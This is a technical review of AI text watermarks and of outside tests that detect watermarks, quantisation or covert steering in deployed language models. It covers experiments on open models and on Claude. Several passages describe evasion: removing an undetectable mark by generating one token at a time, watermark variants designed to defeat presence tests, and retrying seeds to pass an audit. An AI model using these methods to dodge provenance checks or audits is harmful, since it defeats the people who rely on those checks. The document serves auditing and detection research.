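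An outsider can't notice the selection if every response is new, because each response's bits then look like fresh coin tosses, and choosing by coin toss doesn't favour any particular kind of response. But a response that was likely to come up repeatedly would keep the same bits, and the watermark would visibly raise or lower its frequency. Christ and colleagues therefore mark only responses with high empirical entropy and return more predictable ones unchanged. Empirical entropy is −log₂ of the probability of the text that the model actually wrote, so a response with a probability of one in a million has an empirical entropy of about 20 bits.

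Their main construction avoids the thousands of attempts by marking one small choice at a time. It encodes each token in binary, using 17 digits for GPT-4's vocabulary. A number u from the key then determines each digit, as in the toy model with two tokens, except that low numbers now give a 1. The detector adds up ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. The total averages 1 per digit in unmarked text and 1 + 0.69H in marked text, where H is the digit's entropy in bits.

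Using the same numbers for every response would create recognisable similarities between responses. Each response therefore needs its own label, which the software combines with the key to produce new numbers. The detector also needs this label, but the software can't print it in the text.

Christ and colleagues solve this by using the beginning of the response as the label. The software draws the first tokens with ordinary random numbers until their empirical entropy is high enough that the same opening will practically never occur again. From then on, it computes the numbers from the key, the opening and the position. The detector tries each stretch of text as the label and checks whether the tokens after it score unusually high. An extended version chooses a new label whenever enough new entropy has accumulated, so the detector needs only a long enough excerpt.

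The scheme as published is useless for short passages. Its pseudo-code leaves the opening of a text unmarked until the opening's entropy reaches (2/ln 2)λ√ℓ bits, where ℓ is the opening's length in binary digits. With λ = 128 and an average of 2 bits of entropy per token, the unmarked opening is more than 500,000 tokens long. Even with λ = 10, it is about 3,500. The formula is designed for a proof, and a company could use less cautious values.

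Some of this loss is unavoidable. Christ and colleagues explain in the 2024 conference version that a response with low empirical entropy occurs so often that a change in its probability would be noticed. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot mark a predictable answer like "Paris".

This also makes every undetectable watermark removable in principle. If users can specify how a response begins, they can request one token at a time, each time supplying the tokens generated so far as the opening. A single token has too little entropy to carry a mark, so the assembled text is practically unmarked. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, generating an 8,000-token response this way would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48.

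The guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no feasible program can distinguish from random ones. The watermark takes its numbers from such a function. A tester with unlimited time could try every key, so the guarantee holds only against feasible computations.

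Wang and Shang build an undetectable watermark on a different assumption, that it is infeasible to find which few bits in a long row determine whether an answer is odd or even when some of the answers are wrong. This appears to hold when the row is long. Their fast detector belongs to a separate, practical scheme that does not guarantee undetectability. More recently, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, made undetectability a basic requirement and constructed a scheme that also survives a limited number of substitutions and prevents outsiders from forging the mark.

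If one-way functions exist, no feasible keyless test can find every possible intervention, because it would have to find these watermarks too. But the theorem doesn't rule out detecting an intervention that is meant to influence readers. An operator who wants more people to buy a certain product has to make some responses more frequent and others less so. With enough responses, a tester could measure this change if they knew what the distribution of responses should have been.

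### An expectation that may be wrong

Without a key, the tester sees only the combined effect of the model's ordinary behaviour and the intervention. If a chatbot recommends one brand 40% of the time, its baseline could be 40% with no intervention, or 20% with an intervention that adds 20 percentage points. Both explanations predict the same data, so the tester can't distinguish them by collecting more conversations of the same kind.

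A tester must assume a baseline or estimate it from other text. Suppose they expect a certain word in half of all cases, but the unmarked model uses it in 52%. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the test gives a false alarm about 0.7% of the time with 1,000 cases, 61% with 10,000, and practically always with 100,000. The test correctly detects that the expectation is wrong, but the tester may mistake the difference for an intervention.

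Measuring many features makes this problem worse, because small errors add up like small signals. In the test with 10,000 features and 2,900 tokens, if each expectation is wrong by only half a percent of a standard deviation, the errors together produce as much signal as the intervention the test was designed to find. For a word expected half of the time, an error of this size corresponds to a true frequency of 50.25%.

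Detectors that look for machine-written text without a key face the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues note that these detectors' reported error rates typically don't fall below 1 in 1,000, and that detectors trained on older models become less effective on newer ones. OpenAI withdrew its classifier because of low accuracy. The baseline changes when the style of human writing or of unmarked models changes.

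Choosing the key at random avoids most of these problems in keyed detection, but the method still relies on the writer's words being independent of the key. Lin and colleagues warn that this assumption may become less accurate as people read and reuse more watermarked text. Someone who thoroughly rewrites a chatbot's answer may keep enough of its wording to trigger an alarm, and even text that people write entirely themselves may come to correlate with a widely used key.

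## Experiments: looking for hidden changes without the key

Someone without the key can learn very little from a single text, but they can often query the model that produced it. They can ask the same question thousands of times, change one detail of the prompt, or compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. To test these methods, researchers have planted watermarks and other changes in open models and then looked for them from outside.

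### Making a hidden preference repeat

A green list that depends on the preceding tokens has the same colours whenever those tokens recur. Gloaguen and colleagues use this in their fruit test, where a model completes a sentence with one of four fruits after a repeated digit. Suppose an unmarked model picks "plums" 25% of the time. With δ = 2, a digit that makes "plums" green and the other three fruits red raises this share to 71%. A single answer can't show the shift, because an unmarked model also often picks "plums". After 100 answers to the same prompt, the standard error of the share is only about 4 percentage points, so a shift of 46 points is easy to detect.

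The full test combines ten openings of the sentence with nine digits, for a total of 90 prompts and 9,000 answers. For each prompt, the tester converts the share of the most common fruit into log-odds and flags values more than 1.96 standard deviations from the median. If a digit changes the fruit's colour, the values should move in the same direction for all ten openings. The tester therefore counts how many openings moved the same way for each digit, then subtracts the lowest count from the highest.

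To see how large a difference chance would produce, the tester shuffles the 90 values among the prompts 10,000 times and repeats the calculation each time. Even if no shuffle produces a difference as large as the observed one, the p-value could be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. Supporting a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 shuffles.

Watermarks that take their random numbers from a fixed list need a different test. If the software chooses a starting point on the list and follows the list strictly from there, each starting point gives only one response to a given prompt. The tester requests 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long, and counts the different ones. An unmarked model practically never repeats itself at this length. With a watermark, the tester should expect about 251 different continuations if the list has 256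 numbers, and about 791 if it has 2,048.

A third test looks for repeated-context masking, in which the software leaves a token unmarked if its context window has occurred before. The tester asks the model to write a random string and then choose between two fruits. The string creates a new window, so the first choice carries the watermark, but later choices after the same string don't until the software clears its record. The tester collects 75 choices while the window is on record, which show how the model would choose without the watermark, and 75 just after clearing the record by waiting or using other accounts. If the two sets differ, the model probably carries a watermark with this masking.

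Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models. The table gives the range of detection rates at two false positive rates:

| Watermark | Answers used | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | about 9,000 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Fixed lists | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| DiPMark, with masking | 150 | 56–100% | 12–100% |
| δ-reweight, with masking | 150 | 100% | 88–100% |

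(δ-reweight lets the key determine each token completely, so it is easier to notice than DiPMark, which only shifts the probabilities.)

The zeros in the first row come from Qwen2-7B, where the test never detected two of the eight green-list settings at the 5% level and three at the 1% level. On the other five models in that row, the lowest detection rates were 54% at the 5% level and 10% at the 1% level. The row leaves out Yi1.5-9B because its published rates are inconsistent. For some settings, the detection rate is 0% at the 5% level and 100% at the 1% level, although every alarm at 1% is also an alarm at 5%. On unmarked models, the tests raised false alarms in 0 to 10% of runs at the 5% level and in 0 to 3% at the 1% level.

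In all three tests, the tester can query the model at will. A teacher with a suspicious 70-word passage can't use any of them, because the passage shows each choice only once.

The researchers also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, then current commercial models. They found no evidence of a watermark, with p-values from 0.135 to 0.998. But they had no commercial model known to be watermarked, so the result doesn't show how reliably the tests would detect a watermark in one.

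### Watermarks that a test was not designed for

Google released SynthID-Text after Gloaguen and colleagues had finished the first version of their study, so they could try the green-list test on a new scheme. They added SynthID-Text to Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, and the test detected it reliably. Like green lists, SynthID-Text's tournaments favour certain tokens after a given context window, so the test can detect the same kind of repetition.

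The researchers had to adjust the test by repeating the digit exactly as many times as the context window is long, and finding that length can take about 5,000 more queries. They found no mark in Gemini 1.5 Flash when using it through its programming interface, which agrees with Google's account that it marks text on the Gemini website and in the app. They did not test the website, where they would have had to enter the prompts by hand.

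*Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Water-Probe, a single method meant to cover more schemes. It uses two questions with similar answers, such as "Name a country with a large population" and "Name a country with a large area". Before answering, the model has to write a meaningless phrase, such as "D seven tiger", which sets the context window.

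Suppose "India" is more common after "D seven tiger" than after "Y three lion". In an unmarked model, this difference is probably chance and should not recur with the other question. In a watermarked model, the phrase determines which tokens the key favours, so the difference should appear with both questions. The tester ranks the answers by frequency, calculates how the ranks change between each pair of phrases, and measures how similar these changes are for the two questions. A similarity of 1 means the changes match perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

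Fixed lists don't depend on the preceding words, so prescribing a phrase doesn't help. In a second version of the method, the model instead makes up the phrase by choosing a letter, a number and an animal at random. The same stretch of the list tends to produce the same phrase, so grouping the answers by phrase roughly groups them by their place on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested nine open models with 10,000 answers per test. The average similarities were as follows:

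| Watermark | Prescribed phrase | Phrase chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green lists | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Aaronson | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Fixed lists, two variants | 0.03 | 0.42 and 0.73 |

Aaronson's rule is the easiest to notice because, with a single key, it produces the same token whenever the window and the probabilities are the same.

These averages separate marked from unmarked models well, but the study's z-scores are much less reliable. Liu and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the similarity and divide by the standard deviation of only three runs. When the three runs agree closely, the z-score becomes enormous, in one case more than 12,000. For a model whose true similarity is exactly 0.1, a threshold of z > 4 would give false alarms about 1% of the time, compared with the one in 30,000 expected from a normal distribution. The unmarked models stayed below 0.1 and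 raised no alarms in 18 tests, but with so few tests, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%.

In November 2024, they also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models through APIs. The similarities were between −0.005 and 0.028, so they found no watermark here either. They had no independent information about whether these services used one.

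A small change to a watermark can make a test miss it. In one variant of the fixed-list scheme, the numbers on the list only partly determine the choice of token, and the rest is random. The same starting point can then produce many different responses, so counting distinct responses no longer reveals the watermark. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1, Gloaguen and colleagues' test failed to detect this variant, with p-values from 0.33 to 1, while Water-Probe still detected it with p-values below 0.001.

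Liu and colleagues then designed a watermark to defeat their own method. For each response, the software randomly chooses either a key or its opposite, which favours the tokens that the key disfavours. The two effects cancel out over many responses. With one pair of keys, the similarity for a prescribed phrase fell from 0.42 to 0.05. When the model chose the phrase instead, the method still detected the single pair, but with four pairs and a longer phrase the similarity was only 0.07. This design also weakened the watermark for the key holder. After another model paraphrased the text, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

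A watermark with one green list for all positions favours the same tokens after every phrase, so there is no change between phrases to measure. The researchers instead compared each suspected model with the average of eight models and looked for preferences that persisted across prompts. One of the eight was the unmarked version of the suspected model, which an outsider would not normally have. This method found the watermark, but it can't distinguish a watermark from ordinary differences between models. Unmarked Llama 2 13B received a z-score of 4.5, above their lower threshold of 4. When they used a single model for comparison, one test between unmarked GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B gave a z-score of 14, which they would normally count as high confidence.

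### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Open models provide a much better baseline, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the original. Many companies sell access to models such as Llama and may change them without notice. Some save money by quantising them, which means storing the model's numbers with less precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected responses from such a service and from the original model, then used a two-sample test to check whether both sets came from the same distribution. The tester doesn't need to know what kind of change the company may have made.

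Long responses almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where two responses have the same token. They take the average number of matches among the original's responses, add the average among the service's responses, and subtract twice the average between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero.

Suppose that at one position the original writes "grey" and "overcast" equally often, but the service writes "grey" 75% of the time. Two responses from the original match 50% of the time, two from the service match 62.5% of the time, and one from each matches 50% of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.5 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125.

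This measure compares only how common each token is at each position, so it misses some changes completely. Suppose the original writes "cold and grey" and "mild and bright" equally often, and the service writes "cold and bright" and "mild and grey" equally often. The measure is then zero. A measure that compares entire responses would detect this change, but it would need far more samples for longer texts.

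In the main experiments, five models continued 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages. With ten responses of up to 50 tokens per excerpt and a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several levels of quantisation and a green-list watermark with δ = 2.5. It rarely detected the mildest change, from 32 to 16 bits per number.

A tester can detect the watermark without the key because every response to a prompt begins after the same words, so the watermark favours the same tokens each time. But ten responses to each of 25 prompts add up to as many as 12,500 tokens from the service, and the tester needs as many from the original model. Someone with the key can often detect a watermark of this strength in about a hundred tokens.

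Replacing the model entirely is easier to detect. Models from different developers divide text into different tokens, so Gao and colleagues compared characters in these tests, which makes detection harder. The test still had 100% power for most pairs of models, again with ten responses per prompt. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (75%) and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (76%).

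Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, was also detectable. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. This was true even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia excerpts, so training on one kind of text can be detected in another. But fine-tuning alters the model's weights, which affect everything it writes, whereas a hidden instruction to recommend a certain hotel might not change how the model continues encyclopaedia articles.

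In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the original. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag one or two by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. In some cases, the service differed more from the original than a different model would have. The test doesn't show whether the cause was quantisation, a programming error or something deliberate.

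A newer test by Zhu and colleagues (2025), as described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), needs only one response per prompt from the service. The tester compares it with typically 100 responses from their own copy of the model, scoring each response by how highly the copy ranks its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to take any place when the responses are ordered by score. Across many prompts, these places should be evenly spread, and a surplus of high or low places indicates a change. The tester needs the copy's next-token probabilities but not the service's.

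Testers of a closed model can't run the unmodified version. They can compare the service's current responses with records of earlier ones, which would reveal a change since then. But an intervention already present when the records began would be part of the baseline, so the comparison would miss it.

### Recomputing each token

Two-sample tests need many responses because the model's tokens are chosen partly at random. A tester who knows the random numbers used to generate them can remove this variation. Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a company runs a model as agreed. The company discloses the seed, the number from which its software generates all random numbers for a response. An auditor with the same model then recomputes which token should have appeared at each position.

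Most current software draws tokens by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. With suitable random numbers, this is the same selection rule as in Aaronson's watermark, with the seed in place of the key. The auditor therefore resembles a key holder who also knows the next-token probabilities.

In practice, the calculations don't match perfectly because computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the software groups its tasks. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same prompt produced 80 different responses in 1,000 attempts, even though the software always chose the most likely token. To keep these differences from accumulating, the auditor feeds the company's own text into the model and checks each token given the ones before it. More than 98% of tokens then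 match, and the remaining positions usually have only two or three plausible alternatives.

The score for a position is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the company reported. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%, and the seed adds 0.5 to "grey" and 0.2 to "overcast". At temperature 1, using the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the totals are 0.14 and −1.00, so the expected word is "grey". If the response contains "overcast", the gap is about 1.15, which is too large to come from rounding errors of a few hundredths.

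This restores a precise null hypothesis, because only rounding can make an unaltered response differ from the auditor's calculation. Without the seed, even a tester who knew all the probabilities could detect a forced "overcast" in at most 1 in 3,000 cases, at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. With the seed, if rounding never causes a gap of more than 0.1, the forced word produces a larger gap in about 68% of cases. In most of the others, the seed would have led to "overcast" anyway, so forcing the word changed nothing.

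Real rounding errors have no such clear limit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the scores over many tokens and set the alarm threshold with responses from systems they trust. Their method distinguished a model with 4-bit quantisation from the original within 300 tokens, or about 225 words, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that in more than 999 of 1,000 comparisons, a sample from the altered model scored higher than one from the original. (It doesn't mean a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, since AUC depends on all possible thresholds.)

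The experiments also included smaller deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a wrong seed. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all of them reliably. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the change in temperature was harder to detect when the trusted responses came from two types of graphics processor, because the normal differences between processors were larger.

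The method requires the auditor to have the model's weights, the complete prompt, the sampling settings and the seed. The company also has to commit to the seed before it generates the response. Otherwise it could try different seeds until it got the word it wanted, which would take only three or four attempts on average for "overcast".

At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most likely token and needs no seed. Anyone can therefore check an open model's provider today by sending prompts at this setting and comparing the responses with those from their own copy of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did for several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. However, this check misses interventions that act only on the random choice of token, such as Aaronson's watermark, which has no effect at temperature 0.

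If the company also sends compressed records of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. These records show that the right model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. The company could produce the text another way, run it through the model and submit the resulting activations.

Companies with closed models won't give auditors the weights. In theory, they could use cryptography to prove that they ran the right calculation without revealing the weights. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so a proof for 300 tokens would take about nine days.

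### Steering from an unknown source

The tests with a trusted copy can show that a service has changed, but not which part of the system caused the change. Camargo (2026) shows in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that responses alone can never identify that part. Camargo considers undisclosed steering, where an operator changes the token probabilities while the model is running, for instance to favour a sponsor or a political view.

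Suppose a model recommends brand A with probability 20% and brand B with probability 80%. An operator who wants 40% and 60% can add ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 to the logit for A and ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 to the logit for B. A different model could have learned the 40% preference in training and need no steering. Both systems produce the same responses with the same probabilities.

The same calculation works for any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives every desired token some chance. Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and changes to the activations can produce similar behaviour. An auditor who finds a preference for a brand therefore needs other evidence, such as access to the system or the company's records, to show where it came from.

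Camargo suggests several audits but reports no experiments, and he presents no evidence that major providers steer their models in this way. He proposes, for example, asking a chatbot many times to compare brand A with brand B, and equally often to compare B with A. This cancels out any preference for the brand that comes first but not a preference based on quality, so the audit still needs a baseline.

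Another proposal is to compare the service with a reference model on many topics and see where the differences are concentrated. A new version of the model would probably change its responses on many topics, while a sponsorship deal might affect only hotels or headphones. Differences confined to a few topics would be a useful clue, although the operator could have trained the preference into the model instead of adding it later.

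Camargo also discusses secure hardware that signs a record of the weights, the steering rules and the software in use. An auditor could then check whether the company ran the system it had declared. The auditor would still have to judge whether the declared rules were fair.

### What each detection depended on

Gao and colleagues' test comes closest to a general detector because the same procedure found quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning and replaced models. It worked because the testers had the original model and chose prompts that made the changes visible. None of these experiments included a hidden preference for a brand or an opinion, so the tests' power to detect such interventions is unknown.

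| Method | What the tester had to know or control |
|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | The family of watermark, and prompts that repeat its context or starting point |
| Water-Probe | That the key's effect recurs after the same phrase, and two questions with similar answers |
| Gao and colleagues | Responses from the original model, and prompts that the change affects |
| Zhu and colleagues | The original model's probabilities, and prompts that the change affects |
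| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the complete prompt, the settings and, above temperature 0, the seed |

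## Deployed systems: what providers and outside auditors have shown

When Gloaguen and colleagues ran their presence tests on commercial models in 2024, none of the providers had said those models were watermarked. By late 2026, Google said it marks text from Gemini, Anthropic said it marks text from Claude, and OpenAI said it was starting to mark ChatGPT's text in the European Union. Outsiders can now run a presence test on a product that should carry a watermark, although their only evidence that it does is the provider's statement.

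### What the providers disclose

Google has used its watermarking methods in products since 2023, Hindustan Times reports, but it has not always been clear which text is watermarked. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, one person first replied that text from the Gemini API has no watermark, but later checked with the team and corrected the answer to say that it does. Google doesn't publish when it began watermarking each model's text, so it is unclear whether Gloaguen and colleagues missed a watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash or there was none at the time.

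Outsiders can't check Gemini's text for a watermark. Google's detection portal accepts only images, video and audio, and its open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text from launch, wherever they are used. Anthropic is also adding it to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. Six of them may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or a similar setting. Anthropic warns that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal, but doesn't say how short. Its detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, schools and independent researchers, and for some companies that have to check their own output.

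OpenAI announced on October 5, 2026, that it would extend its watermarking to text, in an update to its article *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The watermark, textGrain, will be on by default only for eligible output from ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex in the EU, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. At first, only approved researchers and expert organisations will have access to the detector.

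All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content. The Code is voluntary and was published by the European Commission on June 10, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Act's underlying duty to make such text detectable is binding. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the duty applies "with the exception of very short text". That wording gives no limit in words or tokens, so it leaves unclear whether a provider has to mark a 40-word reply.

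### OpenAI's detection rates

OpenAI gives detection rates by length, while Anthropic and Google do not in these statements. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* reports that these rates are for a target false positive rate of 1% and for subjects such as psychology. The detector did much worse on mathematics and cooking recipes, which leave less choice of wording.

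The bell-curve approximation gives a rough estimate of the detector's performance at a lower false positive rate. For the detector to catch 80% of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1%, their average score must be 3.17 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would catch only about 29% of the same 200-token passages.

The average score, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the passage's length. For a 40-word passage (about 53 tokens), the average would be 1.63. The detector would then catch about 24% of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

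Detecting 90% of watermarked passages at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 500 tokens if we extrapolate from the 200-token result, or about 630 if we extrapolate from the 400-token result. That is roughly 375 to 475 words. The two estimates differ because some passages allow more choice of words than others. If all passages were alike in this respect, doubling the length would have raised the detection rate from 80% to 98%, but it rose only to 95%.

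### Twenty million rated responses

Before adopting SynthID-Text, Google tested it on live traffic. It watermarked the answers to some Gemini users and compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on marked and unmarked answers. Anthropic and Hindustan Times report that there was no statistically significant difference across about 20 million responses. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the thumbs-up rate changed by 0.01%. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

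The trial could detect very small changes in quality. If users gave a thumbs-up to 1% of responses and half of the 20 million responses carried the watermark, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 0.0045 percentage points. With a false positive rate of 5%, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a fall in the thumbs-up rate from 1% to about 0.986%.

The user ratings in Google's trial don't show that the watermark is hard to detect. A user who rates an answer is in effect testing a single response without the key, and the version Google tried preserves the distribution of single responses. In theory, then, the watermark should not change the ratings, averaged over keys, however many users take part. The trial was still useful because a software error or an unlucky key could have made the answers worse.

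A larger sample reduces the random error in the tester's measurement, but it can't reveal a pattern that doesn't affect that measurement. Someone with the key could find the mark in a single long answer from the same trial, because they would measure something else.

An intervention that does affect quality can also be undetectable in an average. Suppose one response in 1,000 is about hotels, and a hidden preference for one chain halves the thumbs-up rate for those responses. The overall rate would fall from 1% to 0.9995%, a change almost thirty times smaller than the smallest the trial could reliably detect. A tester who knew to look only at hotel questions would have a much better chance of detecting the preference.

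### Ten tests of Claude without an alarm

In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the green-list presence test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. Two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, served as controls because Anthropic did not yet list them as watermarked. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detector, so the labeling of models as watermarked or not depends on the company's statements.

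The basic version uses the grid from Gloaguen and colleagues' fruit test, which has 90 cells, one for each combination of ten openings and nine repeated digits. The test's score, S, has a maximum of 10 and is high if one digit shifts the choice of fruit in the same direction for many openings while another digit doesn't.

Desyatirikov first tried the test on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with and without SynthID-Text. With ten answers per cell, S was 10 for the watermarked model and 1 for the unwatermarked one. Even with three answers per cell, the test detected the watermark in all 30 simulated trials.

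Desyatirikov tried ten versions of the test on Fable, with 5 to 13 answers per cell, and none raised an alarm. One was uninformative because the model wrote "pears" in 612 of 628 answers. In the other nine, S never exceeded 2.

The test had several versions because a watermark could have gone undetected for several reasons. One version used up to 24 digits, in case the watermark had a longer context window. Another replaced the digits with nonsense words such as "zorp blen kwid tral", in case the watermark ignored digits. A third had the model write a paragraph about bicycle gears before choosing a fruit, in case Anthropic marked only longer answers. None of these versions detected a watermark.

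Low entropy was not a sufficient explanation either. The choices Desyatirikov measured on Fable had between 0.6 and 0.95 bits of entropy. On the open model, the test detected the watermark in 93% of trials at only 0.26 bits of entropy.

### How an active watermark can escape the test

In Google's published code, SynthID-Text's repeated-context masking ignores the prompt. Desyatirikov changed one line for the open model so that windows in the prompt count as used.

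The presence test asks the model to copy "I ate 3333" from the prompt and add a fruit. With the change, the window before the fruit has already occurred, so the software draws the fruit with ordinary random numbers. The software still marks the rest of the model's writing, but S falls from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the test measures only the fruit, which carries no mark. An operator may have a good reason for such a rule, since it keeps the software from marking text the model copied from the user. The experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic uses this rule.

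Desyatirikov then looked for prompts that would also work with this rule. In one design, the prompt described the number instead of printing it, for example as "four copies of the digit 3". The digits then appeared together for the first time in the answer, and the test detected the watermark with either version of the software. But it also raised an alarm for the unmarked model:

| How the prompt gives the digits | Unmarked | Standard SynthID-Text | Prompt windows count as used |
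|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in full | S = 1 | S = 9 | S = 1 |
| Described in words | S = 6 | S = 8 | S = 8 |

The description had drawn attention to the digit, and the unmarked model already associated certain digits with certain fruits. Its fruit choices varied twelve times as much between digits as they did when it copied the number.

In another design, the model had to write two lines in one answer. The second line used either the same digits as the first, so that masking would switch off the watermark there, or different digits, so that the watermark would stay active. This design passed the check on the open model, where it raised an alarm with both versions of the watermark and no alarm when there was no watermark.

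On Claude, the test flagged Fable, but it also flagged Haiku, which Anthropic did not list as marked at the time. Both models avoided writing the same fruit twice, and their first choice of fruit depended on whether the prompt asked for equal or different numbers. Fable began with "bananas" in 42% of answers when the numbers were equal and in 13% when they were different. Because Fable avoided repeating a fruit, this difference carried over to the second line. Tests on the open model had not revealed this problem.

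### When more answers don't help

The laboratory checks also revealed a limit on how weak a watermark the test can find. Desyatirikov varied the number of tournament rounds in the open model and simulated 30 trials for each setting:

| Tournament rounds | Answers per cell | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 9 | 10 | 100% |

With one round, even 90,000 answers were rarely enough. The test marks a cell as unusual only if it deviates by about two standard deviations, and part of that spread comes from real differences between the openings. Collecting more answers makes the estimates of those differences more precise but doesn't remove the differences, so a shift that is small compared with them stays below the threshold.

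This is a weakness of the particular score. A single round can raise an option's probability from 50% to 75%. A tester could easily see that shift in 1,000 answers to one prompt, but only if they knew the probability should have been 50%.

Using fewer prompts also lowers the detection rate. With a grid of three openings and three digits, it fell to about two thirds, even when the tester knew the exact probabilities. A grid this small has too few possible arrangements for an unusual one to stand out.

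### A large shift and an inconclusive verdict

For the final test, Desyatirikov gave the model a 40-digit number with a space after every digit and asked it to write the number without spaces before choosing a fruit. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. The number without spaces didn't appear in the prompt, so the watermark should be active even if windows in the prompt count as used. The prompt also didn't draw attention to any one digit.

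Desyatirikov wrote down the decision rule before collecting the data. A detection required a p-value below 0.01 on Fable and above 0.05 on Haiku, and refusals could not be concentrated on certain digits. To calculate the p-value, the tester shuffled the nine results separately within each opening, which preserved any general preference for a fruit after a particular opening.

On Fable, S was 4 and the p-value was at most 0.0005. Haiku and Sonnet, which served as a second control, both had an S of 1. The difference was easier to see in how often the models wrote "kiwis". Fable chose it in 68% and 72% of answers when the number ended in 1 and 2 respectively, but in only 20%, 19% and 24% when it ended in 3, 5 and 6.

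To measure the shift, Desyatirikov adjusted the shares for differences between openings, averaged them for each final digit, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. The difference was 0.57 for Fable, compared with 0.07 for Haiku and 0.12 for Sonnet.

Despite this difference, the verdict under the plan was inconclusive. Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. If the filter blocked more answers with "kiwis" after a 3 than after a 2, the remaining answers would show a shift even without a watermark. Later checks made this explanation less likely. The refusal rate in a cell was unrelated to its share of "kiwis", and the shift was still 0.55 in the 73 cells with less than 30% refusals. But Desyatirikov had not planned these checks and did not use them to change the verdict.

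The p-value also depends on the method for estimating random variation, which differs between Gloaguen and colleagues' paper and their published code. The plan used the code's method, but the paper's method gives a p-value of 0.055.

In another test, the number appeared in the prompt without spaces so that the model could copy it. The shift fell to 0.10, and there were no refusals. The smaller shift would be expected if Anthropic's software skips windows from the prompt, but changing the prompt may also have affected the model's own preferences and the filter.

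### The same shift without a watermark

Before the audit of Claude, Desyatirikov could not validate the complete test with the changed masking rule because the small Qwen model often miscopied the long number. A later check used the larger Qwen3-8B and replaced every answer with a wrong number. The test detected the watermark under both masking rules, with a shift of 0.86. But the unmarked model also showed a shift of 0.59, slightly more than Fable's 0.57.

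The last digit apparently influenced which fruit the model chose, in a similar way after every opening. The shift grew from 0.36 with four-digit numbers to 0.41 with eight-digit numbers, but it was only 0.10 when the model copied a 40-digit number printed without spaces. An unmarked model can therefore reproduce both Fable's large shift and its disappearance in the copying test.

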